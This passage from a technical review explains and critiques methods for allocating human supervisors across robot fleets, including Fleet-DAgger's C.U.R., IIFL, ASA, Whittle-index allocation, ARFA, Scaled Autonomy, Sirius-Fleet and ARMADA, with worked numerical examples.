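In Fleet-DAgger, a robot waiting for help keeps acting under its own policy, whereas in the ThriftyDAgger user study it stood still until the supervisor reached it. Fleet-DAgger's formulation has no special action for stopping to wait. Robots 3, 4 and 5 each take another action at this timestep, even though the system has flagged all three as needing help.

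A robot that keeps acting while it waits for help may pass through an unfamiliar state without trouble, which frees the supervisor for another robot. It may also fail and need a hard reset when earlier steering would have been enough. The paper's measure of idle time excludes this wait, because it counts only the time that failed robots spend waiting for and undergoing repair. The priority score depends only on the robot's current state and the policy, so a robot that has needed help for 200 timesteps ranks no higher than one in the same state that has just started to need it.

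C.U.R. deliberately leaves failed robots idle at the start of training. For an initial period, it gives failures a priority of zero, so supervisors steer robots but don't reset them. Hoque and colleagues reason that a robot with a poor policy would soon fail again after a reset, and that people's time is better used teaching the policy through the smaller number of robots still running. In their simulations of 10,000 timesteps, this period lasted 250 steps for a four-legged robot, 1,000 for a humanoid and 2,500, a quarter of the run, for a robot hand.

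The idle time seems to help, at least in simulation. A version of C.U.R. without the initial period completed fewer tasks and had a lower return on human effort in all three simulated environments. But the only loss from an idle robot in these environments is the work it would have done. A delivery robot lying across a pavement would be a stronger reason to send someone at once.

### Return on human effort

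Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation rule by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total supervisor time)

The objective is the expected value of this ratio over the whole time the fleet operates. Total reward is the sum of all robots' rewards, which in the experiments is the number of completed tasks. Total supervisor time is the number of 1s in all the allocation matrices, where each 1 represents one supervisor helping one robot for one timestep. In the simulations, the unit is 100 timesteps. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when nobody helps. One published version of the formula leaves out both the 1 and the factor M/N.

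Consider two invented fleets, each with 100 robots and ten supervisors. The first completes 600 tasks with 20,000 timesteps of help, and the second completes 300 with 4,000. Their returns are

0.1 × 600 / (1 + 200) = 0.30 and 0.1 × 300 / (1 + 40) = 0.73.

The second fleet completes half as many tasks but scores well over twice as high, because it uses a fifth as much help. Which fleet is better depends on what a task is worth. The first fleet's 300 extra tasks took 16,000 extra timesteps of help, or about 53 each. If a timestep is a second, that is about a minute of someone's time per task, which is worth it to deliver an urgent medicine but not to sort a parcel, since the person could sort it by hand just as quickly.

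The formula can also favour a fleet that achieves very little. A fleet that completed ten tasks without any help would have a return of 0.1 × 10 / 1 = 1.0, higher than either of the others. Something similar happened in the robot-hand experiments, where a rule that ranked robots only by novelty had a much higher return than C.U.R. early in training, although it completed very few tasks. Hoque and colleagues conclude that it must have asked for extremely little help at that point. The return should therefore be read together with the number of completed tasks.

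The factor M/N turns the ratio into average reward per robot divided by average working time per supervisor. It makes no difference when comparing rules for the same fleet, but it makes a large difference when the number of supervisors varies, because sharing the same work among twice as many people doubles the score.

### A hundred simulated robots

The benchmark has three tasks. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot has to walk without falling over. In Anymal, a four-legged robot has to walk without landing on its torso or knees. In AllegroHand, a four-fingered hand has to manipulate a cube into a goal state without dropping it. Walking counts as a success only if the robot lasts the whole episode and earns at least 95% of the supervisor's reward.

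Each run had 100 robots, ten supervisors and 10,000 timesteps. Each reset took five timesteps, and supervisors steered a robot for at least five timesteps at a time. The supervisors were programs trained on the task by reinforcement learning, and the robots started from a policy cloned from 5,000 of their actions. Hoque and colleagues gave the behaviour cloning baseline extra demonstrations to match the average amount of help C.U.R. used. They also set the random rule's threshold so that it would use about as much help as C.U.R. All results are averages over three runs.

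C.U.R. completed more tasks than every other rule in all three environments throughout training, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high as a baseline's. C.U.R. used about as much help as random allocation, so its higher return at the end of training came from completing more tasks.

The return also rose over time. It is the total reward so far divided by the total help so far, so it rises only when the fleet's recent return is better than its average up to that point. Hoque and colleagues take this to mean that the fleet learned when to stop asking for help as well as where to send people.

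On AllegroHand, C.U.R. needed more hard resets than the other rules, and its lead in return was smaller. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the robots were still too unskilled, so resetting them promptly mainly gave them more chances to drop the cube.

The tasks completed during training include those in which a supervisor was steering. A rule can therefore score well because the supervisors are skilled and assigned to the right robots, even if the robots learn less. Measuring learning separately requires looking at how the policies performed after training.

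### More supervisors, longer interventions

Hoque and colleagues also varied the set-up while keeping C.U.R. and the 100 robots. With a single supervisor, robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, and idle time became very large. At five timesteps per reset, one supervisor can complete at most 2,000 resets in a run, even if they spend no time steering.

In the two walking tasks, more supervisors meant more completed tasks, but 25 and 50 performed almost the same. Ten gave the highest return, which suggests that larger groups mostly supplied help the robots didn't need. Ten was also the default in the experiments, which would have favoured it if the researchers chose the thresholds and the length of the initial period with that number in mind. On AllegroHand, results were similar with five or more supervisors.

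When the minimum steering time was varied from 1 to 500 timesteps, both extremes hurt performance. With a minimum of one, supervisors left before they had solved the problem. With 20 or more, they stayed too long, and the return fell. Very long minimums also reduced the number of completed tasks, because supervisors were steering some robots while others sat idle. Long interventions may also produce worse training data, because most of the recorded states are ones the supervisor reached, which is the weakness of ordinary demonstrations.

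Slower resets lowered the return and the number of completed tasks. They also lowered the number of hard resets, but this doesn't mean the robots were safer. If each reset takes 500 timesteps, ten supervisors can complete only 200 in the whole run, and a robot that is still waiting for its first reset can't fail a second time. The number of resets is a useful measure of safety only if the robots are moving most of the time.

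### What the robots had learned

After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each learned policy for another 10,000 timesteps, during which the ten supervisors only reset failed robots.

| Policy trained with | Humanoid: tasks / resets | Anymal: tasks / resets | AllegroHand: tasks / resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Random allocation | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
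| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | not tested | not tested | 4,296 / 1,398 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
| The supervisor itself | 894 / 115 | 293 / 1 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

C.U.R. was clearly the best way to run the fleet during training, but these results don't clearly show that it produced the most capable policies. On AllegroHand, the policy trained with random allocation completed 22% more tasks than C.U.R.'s, a gap more than five times the spread between runs. On Humanoid, C.U.R.'s lead over random allocation was within the spread between runs, and on Anymal it tied with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. C.U.R.'s policies needed the fewest resets in both walking tasks, although the difference from random allocation on Humanoid was again small.

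Resets may explain the AllegroHand result. After the initial period, C.U.R. always prioritizes robots that have dropped their cubes, and resets add nothing to the training data. Random allocation doesn't prioritize failed robots, so more of the same total amount of help may have gone to steering. It also samples a wide range of states, including ones where the copies of the policy agree on a mistake. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how the help was divided between resets and steering. Both policies completed about two and a half tasks per reset, so the better one didn't need fewer resets for each task it completed.

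Random allocation also did better than Fleet-EnsembleDAgger on Humanoid and AllegroHand. Novelty may be a poor guide to where teaching is useful, or Fleet-EnsembleDAgger may have received less help, since Hoque and colleagues matched the amount of help only between random allocation and C.U.R.

Failed robots in the same runs spent practically no time queuing for a supervisor. Total idle time divided by the number of resets is almost exactly 5.0 timesteps for every policy except behaviour cloning on Humanoid, and a reset takes five timesteps, during which the robot counts as idle. Behaviour cloning on Humanoid averaged 5.24, so its robots waited about a quarter of a timestep, even though they fell about once every 79 timesteps of walking and kept the supervisors busy 60% of the time.

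With the other AllegroHand and walking policies, ten supervisors had far more time than they needed. The AllegroHand policy trained with random allocation required the most resets of any interactive method, enough to occupy one and a half supervisors full-time. When supervisors have this much spare time, the order in which they reset robots hardly matters. It matters much more during training, when supervisors also have to steer robots, but the table covers only resets.

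### Four real arms

The physical test had four robot arms and two supervisors. Each arm pushed a small cube across a board towards a goal, choosing at each step which of the cube's four sides to push. An arm failed if its cube got to the edge or a corner the arm couldn't reach. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), an account for general readers by the paper's first author, adds that the arms were in two labs about a kilometre apart and that people in a third location steered them by keyboard.

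Each of the four rules was tested in three runs of 250 timesteps. C.U.R. had the most completed tasks, the highest return on human effort, the fewest resets and the least idle time, all by small margins. The return stayed flat over time, so there was no sign that the fleet was learning to need less help. Hoque and colleagues point out that the runs were short and that the initial policy was already fairly good.

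They also blame the novelty estimate. With only four possible pushes, they used a single network that gives each push a probability, and measured novelty by how evenly the probabilities were spread. This estimate, like disagreement between copies of a policy, is misleadingly high where several actions are equally good, such as pushing up or pushing right when the goal is up and to the right. Hoque later suggested another cause, that risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the exact measurements available in simulation.

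In *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision*, Shen (2026) addressed the benchmark's AllegroHand task, in which several different actions can be good. Shen replaced the original network with a diffusion policy and ranked robots by its denoising error, a signal similar to Diff-DAgger's. The new policy succeeded in more episodes than the original type of network. Shen also found that recalibrating the threshold based on the outcomes of attempts kept requests closer to what limited supervision allowed.

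### Free switching and identical supervisors

Hoque and colleagues acknowledge their main simplifications. They assume that supervisors understand a robot's situation perfectly, move between robots without delay, are equally skilled, and would all act the same way. They also assume that every reset takes the same time and that the robots work independently in the same kind of environment.

The absence of a switching delay probably affects the results most. If each switch took 20 timesteps, a minimum-length intervention of five timesteps would occupy a supervisor for 25. Ten supervisors could then complete at most 4,000 such interventions in a run, instead of 20,000. They would spend 20% of their working time helping, compared with 71% if each intervention lasted 50 timesteps. The finding that a minimum of five beats a minimum of 20 may therefore not hold for people. The published pseudocode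 also has no rule to keep a supervisor with the same robot after the minimum time is up, so two supervisors could swap robots for no reason without losing any time in the model.

The physical test shows a limit to treating supervisors as interchangeable. A reset meant moving the cube by hand, which a remote supervisor cannot do. A real fleet would probably need remote operators for steering and on-site staff for resets. Each group would have its own queue, which would remove part of the benefit of sharing supervisors. *IIFL* drops a different part of the assumption and lets the fleet learn from supervisors who do the task in different ways.

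A fixed reset time of five timesteps also makes repairs seem to take little of the supervisors' time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives figures for a physical fleet of almost the same size, in which 96 two-armed robots spent a working day packing phones and their accessories into boxes. At this stage people reset the scene, recorded whether each attempt had succeeded and monitored safety, but gave no corrections. Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, and on average only 65 of the robots were working at any moment. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, so most of the other robots were presumably between attempts. If resetting and labelling took half a minute per attempt, they would keep twelve people continuously busy, whereas in Fleet-DAgger's simulations ten supervisors could reset a hundred robots and still have time to teach them.

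The same project had earlier trained its robots with human-gated corrections, using fleets of different sizes. On two of its harder tasks, success stopped improving as the fleet grew, and on a third it fell. People may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots, though the data also changed with fleet size. From then on, the robots learned only from their own successful attempts, with extra weight on the parts that resembled the moments before a failure. Success at packing phones rose from 79% to 98% in 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data. This approach is the reverse of C.U.R.'s opening period, when people teach and leave the failed robots where they are.

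## Other rules for choosing which robot to help

Fleet-DAgger scores each robot on its own current state and sends supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The scores are quick to compute for a hundred robots, but they rely on a novelty estimate that is misleading when supervisors do the task in different ways. They also don't account for whether two robots have the same problem, how long a repair will take, or which person is best placed to make it. Researchers have proposed other rules that each address one of these shortcomings, some of them before Fleet-DAgger.

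### Supervisors with different habits

If one person steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that predicts a single action may learn the average and hit the obstacle. In 2023, Datta, Hoque and colleagues introduced Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning (IIFL), which changes both the policy and the novelty estimate.

The policy is an energy-based model. Its network takes a state and a possible action and outputs a number called the energy, E(s, a), which is low for actions like the supervisors'. The probability of an action is

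π(a | s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Several different actions can have low energy in the same state, so the policy doesn't have to average them. To estimate novelty, IIFL trains two of these networks on different samples of the data and compares their whole distributions, using a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

D = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions drawn from π₁ + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions drawn from π₂.

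Z(s) takes a lot of computation, but it cancels out of this formula. Suppose the robot can only go left or right. If both networks give both actions an energy of 0, D is 0, even if one network picks left and the other picks right. If one network gives left 0 and right 4, and the other gives left 4 and right 0, D is about 7.7 and the robot moves up the ranking. IIFL helps robots with high novelty before failed robots, the reverse of C.U.R.'s order.

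Datta and colleagues tested supervisors with different strategies in two tasks. In simulation, 100 robot arms had to stack one cube on another. Ten programs supervised them, divided into four groups according to which faces of the cube they gripped. In the physical test, two of the researchers supervised four arms that pushed cubes around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one researcher always chose clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The figures are averages over three runs.

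| Method | Simulated stacking: successes | Physical pushing: successes | Physical pushing: hard resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.3 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Energy-based policy, no steering help | 0.0 | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 7.0 | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| IIFL with random allocation | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| IIFL | 26.7 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

The robot policy stayed fixed during the stacking test, so those figures measure how well the fleet worked with help, not how much it learned. The test still isolates the effect of allocation fairly well. The researchers set the novelty threshold to zero, so every robot qualified for help and no supervisor should have been idle. The reported returns on human effort also imply that all three methods with steering help used the same amount of help. With the same kind of policy and the same amount of help, ranking by novelty produced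 26.7 stacks and random allocation produced none. Part of the gap may arise because random allocation can move a supervisor to another robot after five timesteps, well before a stack is finished.

In the physical test, the policy was retrained twice during each run of 150 timesteps. IIFL's return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. But the energy-based policy had 20.3 successes when people only reset the cubes, so much of the improvement came from the policy rather than better allocation. Resets also took most of the supervisors' time. At five timesteps each, IIFL's 37 resets used 185 of the two supervisors' 300 timesteps, leaving at most 115 for steering.

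IIFL was too slow for robots that have to react several times a second. For 100 robots on one graphics processor, it took about half a second to choose actions and another second to estimate novelty. The simpler networks did both in less than a hundredth of a second.

Shen's fleet ranks robots by the denoising error of a diffusion policy and retrains that policy on the interventions. The fleet had a higher success rate than with the older network, but Shen changed the policy and the ranking signal together, so the result doesn't show that the new ranking was better. Lee and colleagues' Diff-DAgger uses a similar signal for one robot, which asks for help only after its error has exceeded a threshold for several consecutive steps. The person then finishes the task. A threshold set from the training data doesn't determine how many robots will ask at once, so recalibrating it from the outcomes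 of attempts, as Shen did, probably matters more in a fleet than for a single robot.

### Robots that would teach the same lesson

If ten delivery robots that share a policy stop at the same unfamiliar kind of kerb, ranking robots by novelty may assign ten supervisors to the same problem. In *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025) therefore choose which robots to help as a set, rather than ranking them individually. Their method, Adaptive Submodular Allocation (ASA), also allows for unreliable network connections between supervisors and robots.

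A submodular function is one with diminishing returns: adding an item to a small set increases the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, if A is part of B and x is in neither,

f(A with x) − f(A) ≥ f(B with x) − f(B).

Oguzhan A. (2024), in an account on the research group's website, gives the value of helping a set of robots X as

f(X) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cⱼ Mⱼᵢ

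where the sum covers every robot i in the fleet and the maximum covers the robots j in X. Mⱼᵢ is how much robot i benefits when a supervisor helps robot j, and cⱼ represents the reliability of robot j's connection. Each robot in the fleet counts only the most useful lesson, so a second, similar lesson adds little.

In an invented example, robots 1 and 2 are both failing to grasp transparent bottles, robot 3 is struggling with a crumpled bag, and there are two supervisors.

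| Robot that gets help | Value for robot 1 | Value for robot 2 | Value for robot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Robot 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ranking the robots separately puts robots 1 and 2 first, and helping both gives a total value of 10 + 9 + 0 = 19. ASA also starts with robot 1, but then calculates how much helping each remaining robot would add to the total. Helping robot 2 would add only 1, by raising its value from 8 to 9, while helping robot 3 would add 5. ASA therefore picks robot 3, for a total of 23.

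If robot 1's connection works only half the time, its expected value falls to 9, so ASA starts with robot 2 and then adds robot 3. ASA updates its estimates of the connection probabilities as it observes which connections succeed. It stops assigning supervisors when the best remaining gain is below a threshold. With a threshold of 6, the second supervisor would stay free in both cases.

Picking robots one at a time in this way achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected value. This guarantee applies to the value the formula calculates, so its usefulness depends on how accurately the formula's inputs estimate what each robot would learn from another's correction.

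Akcin and colleagues simulated 100 robots in four environments under various network conditions, including a scenario based on a real 5G network. ASA had a higher return on human effort than the competing rules in every scenario, by a factor of up to 3.37. This measure favours rules that, like ASA, are designed to leave supervisors free when more help would add little.

ASA is better suited to teaching robots than to rescuing them. In the example, robot 2 is left in front of its bottle while the supervisors help robots 1 and 3, and it benefits from robot 1's lesson only after the shared policy is retrained. Fleet-DAgger's simulations update the policy at every timestep, so robot 2 can benefit almost immediately. In a fleet that retrains overnight, robot 2 would still need a person's help.

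### Why the most urgent robot may have to wait

Helping a robot also changes what help it will need later. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies this effect with a robot policy that never changes. The robots deliver packages in a simulated city by passing through a series of waypoints. At each step, a robot may move on, stay where it is or get stuck, with probabilities that depend on its location and on whether an operator is steering it. A stuck robot waits until an operator helps. Each robot incurs a penalty at every step until it reaches its goal, and the aim is to minimise the total penalty.

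An exact solution must consider every combination of robot states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses which slot machine to play. Ordinarily only the chosen machine changes, but in a restless bandit the others change too, as robots do when nobody is helping them.

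The standard shortcut is the Whittle index, which can be calculated separately for each robot. If operators charged a fee for each step of help, the index would be the fee at which getting help and going without it were equally good. Help is worth buying at any lower fee. The operators then help the robots with the highest positive indices.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Each robot is finished once it is free or across the junction, and costs count for 1% less with every step into the future.

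| Robot | Situation | Cost per step | Effect of one step of help | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stuck | 4 | 10% chance of freeing it | 40 |
| 2 | Stuck | 2 | 50% chance of freeing it | 99 |
| 3 | Working, at a busy junction | 2 | Crosses for certain; alone, it has a 50% chance of crossing and a 50% chance of getting stuck like robot 1 | 198 |

When the fee equals the index, paying for help is no better than never paying, so help is compared with leaving the robot stuck forever. For robot 1, staying stuck has a total cost of 4 / 0.01 = 400. One step of help has a 10% chance of avoiding this cost from the next step on, which is worth 0.99 × 0.1 × 400 ≈ 40. The same calculation gives 0.99 × 0.5 × 200 = 99 for robot 2. For robot 3, help removes a 50% chance of a cost of 400, which is worth 0.99 × 0.5 × 400 = 198.

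Robot 1 causes the largest loss at every step, but it comes last. Freeing it takes ten steps of help on average, compared with only two for robot 2, which would stay stuck while robot 1 is being helped. Robot 3 hasn't failed, but one step of help may prevent a long repair. A first-come, first-served queue would ignore these differences, and C.U.R. would put both stuck robots ahead of robot 3.

The index exists only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't worthwhile before. This can fail when repairs are slow. A higher fee makes a long repair more expensive, so a single step of preventive help can become more attractive as the fee rises. Dahiya and colleagues show that the problem never arises when an operator can drive a stuck robot straight on to its next waypoint. If the operator first has to restore the robot where it stands, an index is guaranteed when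 the robot doesn't get stuck too often and each step of help has a good enough chance of fixing it. In their example, that chance has to be at least 14.62%. (The probabilities they list give about 20% in their own formula, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

These conditions are stricter than necessary. Out of 1,000 randomly generated problems with the same 1% discount, 940 had an index but only 452 passed the test.

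In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's cost stayed within about 13% of the optimum. In larger fleets of up to 25 robots, it did better than the simpler rules that the researchers could run. The worst rule was to help only robots that were already stuck, choosing at random when there were more than the operators could help. Once the indices were known, the index rule took under two millionths of a second to choose with nine robots and three operators, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

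The simulated robots had at least a 10% chance of getting stuck at each step they took alone, so prevention may matter less in a fleet that seldom fails. The method also needs to know all the probabilities in advance, but in a learning fleet these would change with every policy update. Helping one robot in such a fleet would also change the prospects of the others, but the separate calculations for each robot assume that it would not.

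A single robot may also need to decide when to use available help. In a 2023 thesis, Dahiya plans routes for robots whose operator is free only at certain times. Under the best plan in one example, the robot declines help early and uses it on a later stretch, where it saves more time. With several robots, each scheduled period of help leaves less operator time for the rest, so the savings have diminishing returns, as in ASA. Scheduling the robot with the largest saving first, then the next, achieved over 80% of the best possible reduction in travel time for groups of two to five robots.

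The restless-bandit model assumes that a stuck robot cannot free itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies AI agents that can still find missing information themselves after asking a person for it, and this ability changes which agent the person should help. If only the person can supply the answers, every answer takes equally long, and the agents have no other work meanwhile, the best order is to answer the most important question first. Robots like Fleet-DAgger's, which keep acting while they wait, are more like the agents that can sometimes solve their own problem.

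### Matching a failure to a person

All of these methods except IIFL treat supervisors as interchangeable, and IIFL still doesn't choose between them. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) presents Adaptive Robotic Failure Allocation (ARFA), which decides whom to call after a robot has failed. ARFA learns about the people and does not change the robot's policy.

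ARFA keeps an estimated range for each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness. After every failure, it adjusts these ranges according to whether the operator fixed the problem in time. It assigns a new failure to the operator with the highest value of

Λ × (R − C), where R = u(1 + τ) / (1 + u).

Λ measures how well the operator's estimated abilities match what the failure requires, u is the urgency of the failure, and τ is higher for operators who have been quick in the past. C is the operator's share of the total repair time so far, so operators who have done more of the work are less likely to get the next repair.

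When urgency is low, the formula can favor a less suitable operator. Suppose u is 0.1 and two operators have each done half the work, so C is 0.5 for both. The local operator is a perfect match (Λ = 1) and quick (τ = 0.7), which gives 1 × (0.155 − 0.5) = −0.35. The remote operator is a poor match (Λ = 0.4) and slower (τ = 0.35), which gives 0.4 × (0.123 − 0.5) = −0.15. The remote operator gets the job because multiplying a negative number by a low ability brings it closer to zero. Genua and colleagues attribute some failed repairs in their simulation to workload balancing, but this effect may also have contributed.

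The simulation had one local and one remote operator and 100 failures in each of 20 trials. Operators had between 50 and 100 seconds for a repair, depending on its urgency. They finished 95% of repairs in time with ARFA, compared with 78% with random allocation. But the local operator never took more than 50 seconds, so always calling that person would have meant finishing every repair in time. ARFA is a compromise between speed and a fair division of work, and random allocation is a weak baseline for both.

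Genua and colleagues then ran a study with 20 people in pairs. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves while each pair solved small Sudoku puzzles. One person wore an augmented-reality headset in the room, and the other worked remotely from a screen. The robot simulated failures such as a bad grasp or a hidden object, and stayed idle until someone resolved them.

| Average | Random allocation | ARFA |
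|---|---|---|
| Total duration of failures | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to finish the task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures resolved in time | 69% | 85% |
| Difference between the operators' repair times | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

The robot's idle time fell by about 18%, and participants solved puzzles at the same rate. Judging by the averages, ARFA seems to have mostly moved work from the remote operator to the person in the room. The local person's repair time rose from around 90 seconds to at least 110, while the remote operator's fell from around 220 to at most 146. The study did not compare ARFA with a simple rule, such as calling the local person unless they had already done more than their share.

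With only one robot, there was no need to choose which failure to deal with first, so ARFA would need another rule for that in a fleet. ARFA also learns about an operator only from the jobs it assigns, so someone who starts badly may get few chances to improve their record. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes a bidding system by Costen and colleagues that addresses this problem by weighing the immediate benefit of help against what the system would learn about the operator.

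### Learning whom the operator would choose

Another approach is to imitate a person's choices. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) reason that a person can monitor four robots and choose sensibly between them, but cannot do so with twelve. Their system learns a score φ for each robot's state from the person's choices among four robots, then uses the scores to choose among twelve.

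The model assumes that the person picks robot i with probability

e^φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^φ(sⱼ)

where the sum covers all the robots. If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The system learns from comparisons, so when the person helps the first robot, it doesn't conclude that the second was fine. A simpler model that classified each state as "helped" or "not helped" would make exactly that mistake. In simulations with twelve robots, where a program stood in for the person, the comparison model picked the same robot as the program's true scores 79% of the time, against 32% for the simpler one.

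Twelve people then guided twelve simulated robots through rooms with hazards in a video game. They chose which robot to guide in one condition, and in the other the system switched them to the highest-scoring robot every 15 timesteps. Robots that weren't being guided followed their own policy. The fleets earned significantly more reward when the system chose, and participants rated the ease of guiding the robots 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9 when they chose for themselves. In a pilot study, the system only highlighted the suggested robot, but users found this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

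Retraining the robot policy on the new corrections is an optional last step. It improved the policy slightly in the user study, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Swamy and colleagues suspect that switching only every 15 timesteps produced too few informative corrections.

The system has no threshold for asking, so the person is always steering a robot, even when none needs help. It directs the person's attention without reducing how much is required. The learned scores also reflect where a particular policy tends to fail. One participant's model favoured robots near the goal because the policy trained on that person's demonstrations could not finish the task. If retraining fixed that weakness, the system would keep sending the person to robots near the goal until it had learned from a new set of choices.

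## Physical robots sharing an operator: Sirius-Fleet, ARMADA and Recova

Researchers tested most allocation rules in simulation, where a program usually plays the supervisor and repairs take a known time. Three recent systems, Sirius-Fleet, ARMADA and Recova, call real people to help real robot arms. They focus mainly on recognising trouble from camera images and, in Recova's case, on having the robot try to fix the problem before it calls anyone. They focus little on choosing which robot to help first.

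### Sirius-Fleet: alerts that ask a person to watch

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sirius-Fleet, in which one policy handles many tasks. A separate network, called a world model, predicts embeddings of future camera images, which are short lists of numbers that summarise each image. While a robot works, the world model generates 20 possible futures, each 20 timesteps long, and two predictors score them.

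The first predictor is a classifier that estimates whether the robot is heading for failure. Its failure examples are the periods just before operators took over in the latest round of work, so it learns what operators consider dangerous. The second predictor measures novelty as the distance from the predicted embeddings to the nearest cluster of embeddings from earlier attempts at the same task.

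The novelty threshold depends on how much help the task has needed. If people controlled the robot for a share p of the time, the threshold is the distance at percentile

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 e^(−3.2(1 − p))

of a set of reference distances. For a task in which people did 80% of the work, θ is about 86, and the most unfamiliar 14% of the reference states would trigger an alert. At 10% human control, θ is about 94 and only 6% would. (The printed formula has p where this one has 1 − p, which would make the system more sensitive as the robot improved. The plot of the curve uses 1 − p.) Even with no human control at all, θ stops at 94.5, so this predictor doesn't fall silent by itself. The failure classifier has no such floor, because it retrains on recent takeovers and has no quota of alerts to fill.

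When Sirius-Fleet raises an alert, the person watches the robot and decides whether to take over. This makes a false alarm easy to dismiss, but the watching still takes time, and the study's version of return on human effort counts only interventions. People also had to watch everything in the first of the three rounds, since the predictors had no takeovers to learn from yet.

Over the three rounds, the policy's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and by 45% on a real arm with ten tasks. When people were available to help, success exceeded 95% in both settings. Sirius-Fleet also did better than ThriftyDAgger in a comparison on five simulated tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate needs a lot of data and did not follow the robot's progress.

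The alerts matched human judgement better on some tasks than on others. An operator watched complete attempts at several simulated tasks and took over whenever a state looked unsafe. The overlap between these takeovers and the predicted failures ranged from 45% for turning off a tap to 99% for setting up a coffee mug. Five operators took part in the experiments, but the paper does not report how many robots each one served at a time or how long any robot waited. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project with 16 two-armed robots, whose operators stepped in when they judged it necessary. It does not give the number of operators, so the number of robots per operator is again unknown.

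### How ARMADA recognises a failure

In *ARMADA* (first posted October 2025, revised 2026), Yu, Lv and colleagues built a system in which several robots send requests to a shared queue. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares a robot's current attempt, or rollout, with 50 human demonstrations of the same task. The policy's own encoder turns the camera images from a rollout and a demonstration into two sequences of embeddings, and FLOAT measures how far apart the two sequences are.

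It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Suppose a demonstration has m steps and the rollout has n steps so far. Each demonstration step holds 1/m of a pile of sand, and each rollout step is a hole with room for 1/n of it. Moving sand from demonstration step i to rollout step j costs cᵢⱼ per unit, which is low when the two images have similar embeddings. If μᵢⱼ is the amount moved between them, the distance is

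λ = the smallest possible value of Σᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

over all ways of filling every hole. FLOAT repeats the calculation for each demonstration and keeps the lowest λ as the robot's score. A robot that closely follows any one of the 50 demonstrations therefore gets a low score, even if it does the task differently from the other 49.

In an invented example, a demonstration has two steps, reaching for a mug and lifting it. The distance is 0.1 when reach is matched with reach, 0.2 when lift is matched with lift, and 0.6 for any mismatch. A robot that reaches and lifts scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A robot that reaches and then stalls produces two images of reaching. Half of the weight must still be matched with the lifting step, at a distance of 0.6, so the score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. A stall can therefore raise the score as much as a wrong movement does.

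The published formula compares the rollout with whole demonstrations even when the robot has barely started, so every robot should start with a high score. The paper doesn't explain how FLOAT avoids false alarms at that point.

FLOAT raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which starts at the 90th percentile of the scores from successful rollouts and moves by 2.5 percentile points after each mistake. The threshold should go down after a missed failure and up after a false alarm. The paper states the reverse, which is probably a slip, since it would make the detector less sensitive after each missed failure. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds to meet a budget for requests, whereas FLOAT adjusts its threshold in response to errors and does not limit how often the robots ask.

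Someone has to notice these errors before they can be corrected. False alarms are easy to recognise because a person answers them, but missed failures are harder because the detector is there so that nobody has to watch robots that haven't raised an alarm. In the multi-robot system, an attempt that runs as long as the longest demonstration without an alarm counts as a success, and the robot starts the next attempt. A missed failure would therefore enter the training data as a good example unless an operator happened to notice it.

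### A queue and a rewind

When FLOAT raises an alarm, the robot puts a message in a queue, and the system assigns the oldest message to a free operator. This first-come, first-served rule, also used in the ThriftyDAgger user study, doesn't account for how urgent a failure is or what the fleet might learn from the correction. In the pseudocode, the robot appears to stop and wait after sending its message.

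By then, the operator may be unable to fix the problem by steering alone. Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a cup of marbles while trying to grasp it. An operator who took control then would have nothing useful to demonstrate. ARMADA therefore rewinds the robot to an earlier point in the attempt while a person puts the objects back as they were, so that the correction starts from a state in which the task can still succeed.

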